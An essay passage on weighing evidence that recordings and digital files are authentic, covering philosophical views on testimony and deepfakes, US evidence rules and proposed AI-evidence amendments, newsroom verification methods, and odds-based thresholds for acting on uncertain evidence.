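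What a missing signature indicates also depends on why it is missing. Jia and colleagues distinguish three cases: a credential that never existed, one that was lost as the file circulated, and one that is present but no longer valid. The ratio of 0.4 combines the first two cases, so it would not apply to a file from a camera that the viewer knew could not sign.

### Recordings and testimony

David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. He argued that we should believe a report of something improbable only if a false report would be even more improbable. The ten vouchers alone fail that test, because odds of 0.7 to 1 mean the picture is more likely to be fake than genuine.

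Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that experience teaches them when to doubt. He pointed out that if people believed nothing until they had found reasons to, they would have to reject almost everything they heard. Open-source projects that welcomed strangers' patches by default were closer to Reid's view, while PGP is closer to Hume's because it gives no weight to an introducer until the user decides to trust them.

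In 1837 the mathematician Charles Babbage replied to Hume by calculating that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability, if they tell the truth more often than not. With the illustrative rates above, seven confirmations would outweigh odds of a million to one against. But if there is a 5% chance that a single fabricator is behind all the confirmations, no number of them could outweigh odds worse than 20 to 1 against. Babbage's argument is correct for independent witnesses, but online it is hard to know whether witnesses are independent.

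Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings regulate testimony. A recording can settle a dispute about what someone said, and the possibility that one exists gives even people without good will a reason to be truthful. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, witnesses have less reason to be careful, so testimony would become less reliable even about events that nobody recorded.

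Don Fallis, another philosopher, is more concerned with how much information a video carries. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes his view that fakes that are cheap to make would leave videos "no more probative, than a drawing". Likelihood ratios show why. Suppose a convincing video appears in 60% of cases when an event has happened and in 0.1% when it has not, which gives a ratio of 600. If such fakes raise the second figure to 10%, the ratio falls to 6, even if this video is genuine and the viewer has never been fooled.

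Both arguments have critics. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disputes Rini's and Fallis's conclusions and doubts that deepfakes are especially good at producing believable political misinformation. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that predictions of disaster rest on a mistaken picture of how recordings give us knowledge. People could stage, crop and retouch photographs long before AI. Recordings were reliable to the extent that the people who made and published them followed certain norms and others punished violations. On this view, faking is a social problem that better technology cannot solve alone.

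Camera signatures support much of Habgood-Coote's argument. When Nikon revoked its certificates, honest photographers' pictures lost their proof of origin even though the pictures hadn't changed. The signatures' value had depended on how Nikon ran its service. But Fallis's worry still applies to a video from a stranger, because the viewer may not know whether anyone involved followed any norms. A signature can help distinguish that video from the growing number of unsigned ones, as long as signatures remain hard for forgers to get.

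### What US courts accept

US federal courts already use vouchers and cryptographic evidence together. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that side claims, but it does not have to convince the judge that the recording is genuine. Often a witness who knows the facts says that the recording is accurate. The side can also describe the process that made the recording and show that this process produces accurate results.

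Two additions to Rule 902, in force since December 1, 2017, let a written certificate replace live testimony about some digital evidence. Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, explains what they cover:

- Rule 902(13) is for records that an electronic system generates, such as the contents of a website or the log of a building's entry system. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result.
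- Rule 902(14) is for data copied from a phone, disk or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification has authenticated the copy. In practice this means comparing hashes, and JD Supra explains that the copy's hash must be identical to the original's.

The side offering the evidence must also notify its opponent, who can then challenge it. In both cases the court relies on a person who vouches for the machine. An exact copy of an AI-generated video would pass the hash comparison.

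A lawyer using a Content Credential would probably rely on Rule 902(13) and find someone to certify the camera's signing system. The certifier would need to know how the system can fail. For example, an expert who certified the Nikon Z6 III without knowing about its multiple-exposure feature could have helped get the picture of the pug pilot admitted as evidence.

A witness can authenticate a video that has no technical history. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, by the technology lawyer Brown (2026), describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defence pointed out that AI can make convincing fakes but offered no evidence that this video was fake. The Iowa Supreme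 Court ruled that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video under the state's version of Rule 901.

Recognising details like these is different from judging by eye whether a recording looks real. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, judged whether 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts were authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They accepted too many fake images and audio clips and rejected too many real videos and texts. Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about the type of media they judged least accurately. A juror's impression that a video "looks real" should therefore carry almost no weight, though jurors may not realise this.

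### The proposed rules on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has been considering two additions. One is a working draft on deepfakes, called Rule 901(c). Under this draft, a party that calls an item fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. If the party does so, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

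This second step would raise the standard considerably. The committee explains in its draft note that a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake might deceive the witness too. On the illustrative figures for the bridge, the signature would meet the required 50%, but ten vouchers without a signature would not. *Amyda* would probably be decided the same way under such a rule, because the defendant never presented the evidence the first step requires. If he had, prosecutors without the original device might have struggled to meet the higher standard.

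The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of evidence a challenger could use. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who has held the evidence. Missing metadata should count for little when the file has passed through a platform that strips it from every file. If judges gave it too much weight, people with ordinary phones and no archive would find it harder than companies with complete records to defend genuine recordings.

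Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the first step easier by requiring a challenger only to give a specific reason to suspect AI. The other side would then have to prove authenticity to the same standard. According to Legal Theory Blog, they also want courts to check the item's origin and chain of custody routinely, without letting any single tool decide the matter. Their version would probably expose more fakes, but it would also give litigants an easy way to force an opponent into costly proof.

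Both versions reject the unsupported claim that anything could be fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports similar guidance for Canada, where judges should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration.

The other addition, Rule 707, concerns evidence that a party openly presents as the output of a machine. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee narrowed the rule to AI in May 2026. Under the revised text, the party would have to show that the output is helpful, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably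 applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this.

A deepfake detector's result would fall under the revised Rule 707 if a lawyer offered it without an expert. An ordinary signature check probably would not, because it applies a fixed mathematical test and makes no prediction. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not satisfy Rule 707, because the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules treats showing that an output is authentic as different from showing that it is reliable.

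Neither proposal is in force. In May the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 and to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on October 15. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

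The main argument for waiting is that few cases have come up. In a survey of federal judges in January 2026, only 15 of 931 respondents said a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake. Brinsa objects that this counts only fakes that somebody noticed. In a Texas case that one judge mentioned in the survey, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The case shows that a fake can get past prosecutors, though not how often, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

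### How a newsroom checks a video

Journalists often have to decide within hours, without the original file or a witness they can question. Jia and colleagues outline how a newsroom might handle a viral video that has lost its credentials. Detectors identify parts of the video to examine more closely. Reporters then trace where the video came from and compare what they find with the time and place it supposedly shows. They record their conclusions about the origin and the caption separately, because the evidence may support one but not the other.

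Tracing content to its source helps reporters avoid counting one person's fabrication as several independent reports. If ten accounts post the same video of a collapsed bridge, reporters look for the earliest copy and try to contact whoever uploaded it. The nine reposts add no evidence that the bridge collapsed. A second video from a different angle, by someone with no link to the first uploader, is far more useful, because a forger would have to make two fakes that agree about the traffic, the weather and the order in which parts of the bridge fell.

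To check the place, investigators match buildings, signs and hills against maps and satellite pictures. Shadows can help to check the time. If an upright object of height H casts a shadow of length L on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, e, satisfies

tan e = H / L.

If a 6-metre lamp post in the video casts a 6-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If the caption gives a time when the sun over that town was at 15 degrees, the shadow should have been about 22 metres long, and the caption is almost certainly wrong. A match would be weaker evidence, because the sun reaches most heights twice a day and on many days of the year, though the direction of the shadow can narrow the possible times. A forger who thinks of the shadows can also get them right.

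Detectors need more caution. Jia and colleagues report that one detector was 79.4% accurate overall on a test of shared and re-digitised images, but only 1.4% accurate on the re-digitised ones, such as photographs of a screen. Newsrooms receive exactly this kind of copy, so a reporter who looked only at the overall figure would trust the result far too much.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

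How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose that acting on a genuine item brings a gain G, and acting on a false one causes a loss L. Acting is worthwhile on average if the odds that the item is genuine are greater than

L / G.

The figures in this table are again illustrative.

| Decision | Gain if genuine | Loss if not | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent buys a small translation | 2 cents | 1 cent | 1 to 2 |
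| A supplier ships valves to Keller | £60 | £540 | 9 to 1 |
| A project merges a stranger's change into widely used software | £1,000 | £10 million | 10,000 to 1 |

The ERC-8004 standard recommends similar tiers. Customer ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis might need a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation. This is sensible for small purchases, since the buyer of a two-cent translation would learn little about its quality from an attestation. For the valves, a supplier would want Keller's signed delegation, and perhaps an attestation with an endorsement of the server's location. If the order started from the same prior odds as the bridge, and its evidence were as strong as the bridge's vouchers and signature, it would pass the test at 42 to 1. It would narrowly fail if one in five forged signatures came from somebody who also controlled the vouchers.

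Jia and colleagues apply the same principle to platforms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 videos out of 10,000 are fake, it will flag 90 fake videos and 495 genuine ones. Reviewers can usefully check those and ignore the other 9,415. But a platform that publicly labelled every flagged video as fake would be wrong about 85% of the time. Jia and colleagues would require stronger evidence before a platform restricts a video or stops its owner earning money from it, and the strongest before it publicly names someone as responsible.

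Tiers have a weakness when many small decisions add up to a large loss, because a provider can cheat a million customers out of a cent each. The relevant loss is therefore the total that one attacker could take before anyone noticed. A limit like AgentValve's can cap how much of that total is at risk at any moment.

Better evidence may not be enough for the most serious decisions. If the vouchers' ratio cannot exceed 20 and the signature's is 60, then even if the two are independent, they can raise even odds to at most 1,200 to 1, well short of the 10,000 to 1 needed to merge the stranger's change. Hardware proof of who wrote the change would not help much, because Jia Tan could have signed every file with a perfectly secure key.

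The project can reduce the possible loss instead. If it releases the change to 1% of users first, and a backdoor would be found before the rest installed it, the loss falls to £100,000 and the required odds fall to 100 to 1. Something similar limited the damage from XZ, because Freund found the backdoor while it was still in test versions of Linux.
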